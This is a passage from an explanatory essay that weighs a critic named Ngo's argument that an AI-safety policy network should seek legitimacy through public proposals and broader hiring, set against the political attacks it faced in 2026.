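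The attacks of 2026 fit Ngo's prediction, but they aren't strong evidence for his advice. AI companies and investors had billions of dollars at stake and would probably have attacked any group that wanted strict rules, however humble it was. Following his advice might still have given them fewer grounds for attack. The network would have been harder to portray as a secretive elite if the licensing proposal had been public and the fellows had come from a wider range of organisations.

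One reply to Ngo is that the network should get better at winning. If a catastrophe is likely within a few years, its members may not have time to wait for the public and competent officials to agree with them. But anyone sure of being right could make the same argument, including people who think slowing AI down would be the catastrophe. The argument also assumes the network would win, which looks doubtful against the White House and much of the industry.

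Ngo argues for legitimacy mostly on strategic grounds, because power-seeking provokes a backlash. That is a reason to worry about how the network looks, and someone who accepted only that reason could set up an advisory board of outsiders and ignore it. His suggestion about hiring is harder to adopt just for appearances. If a funder gave fellowships to capable people who doubted that AI was very dangerous, and they kept their doubts, some of them would end up in Senate offices advising against the funder's own proposals.
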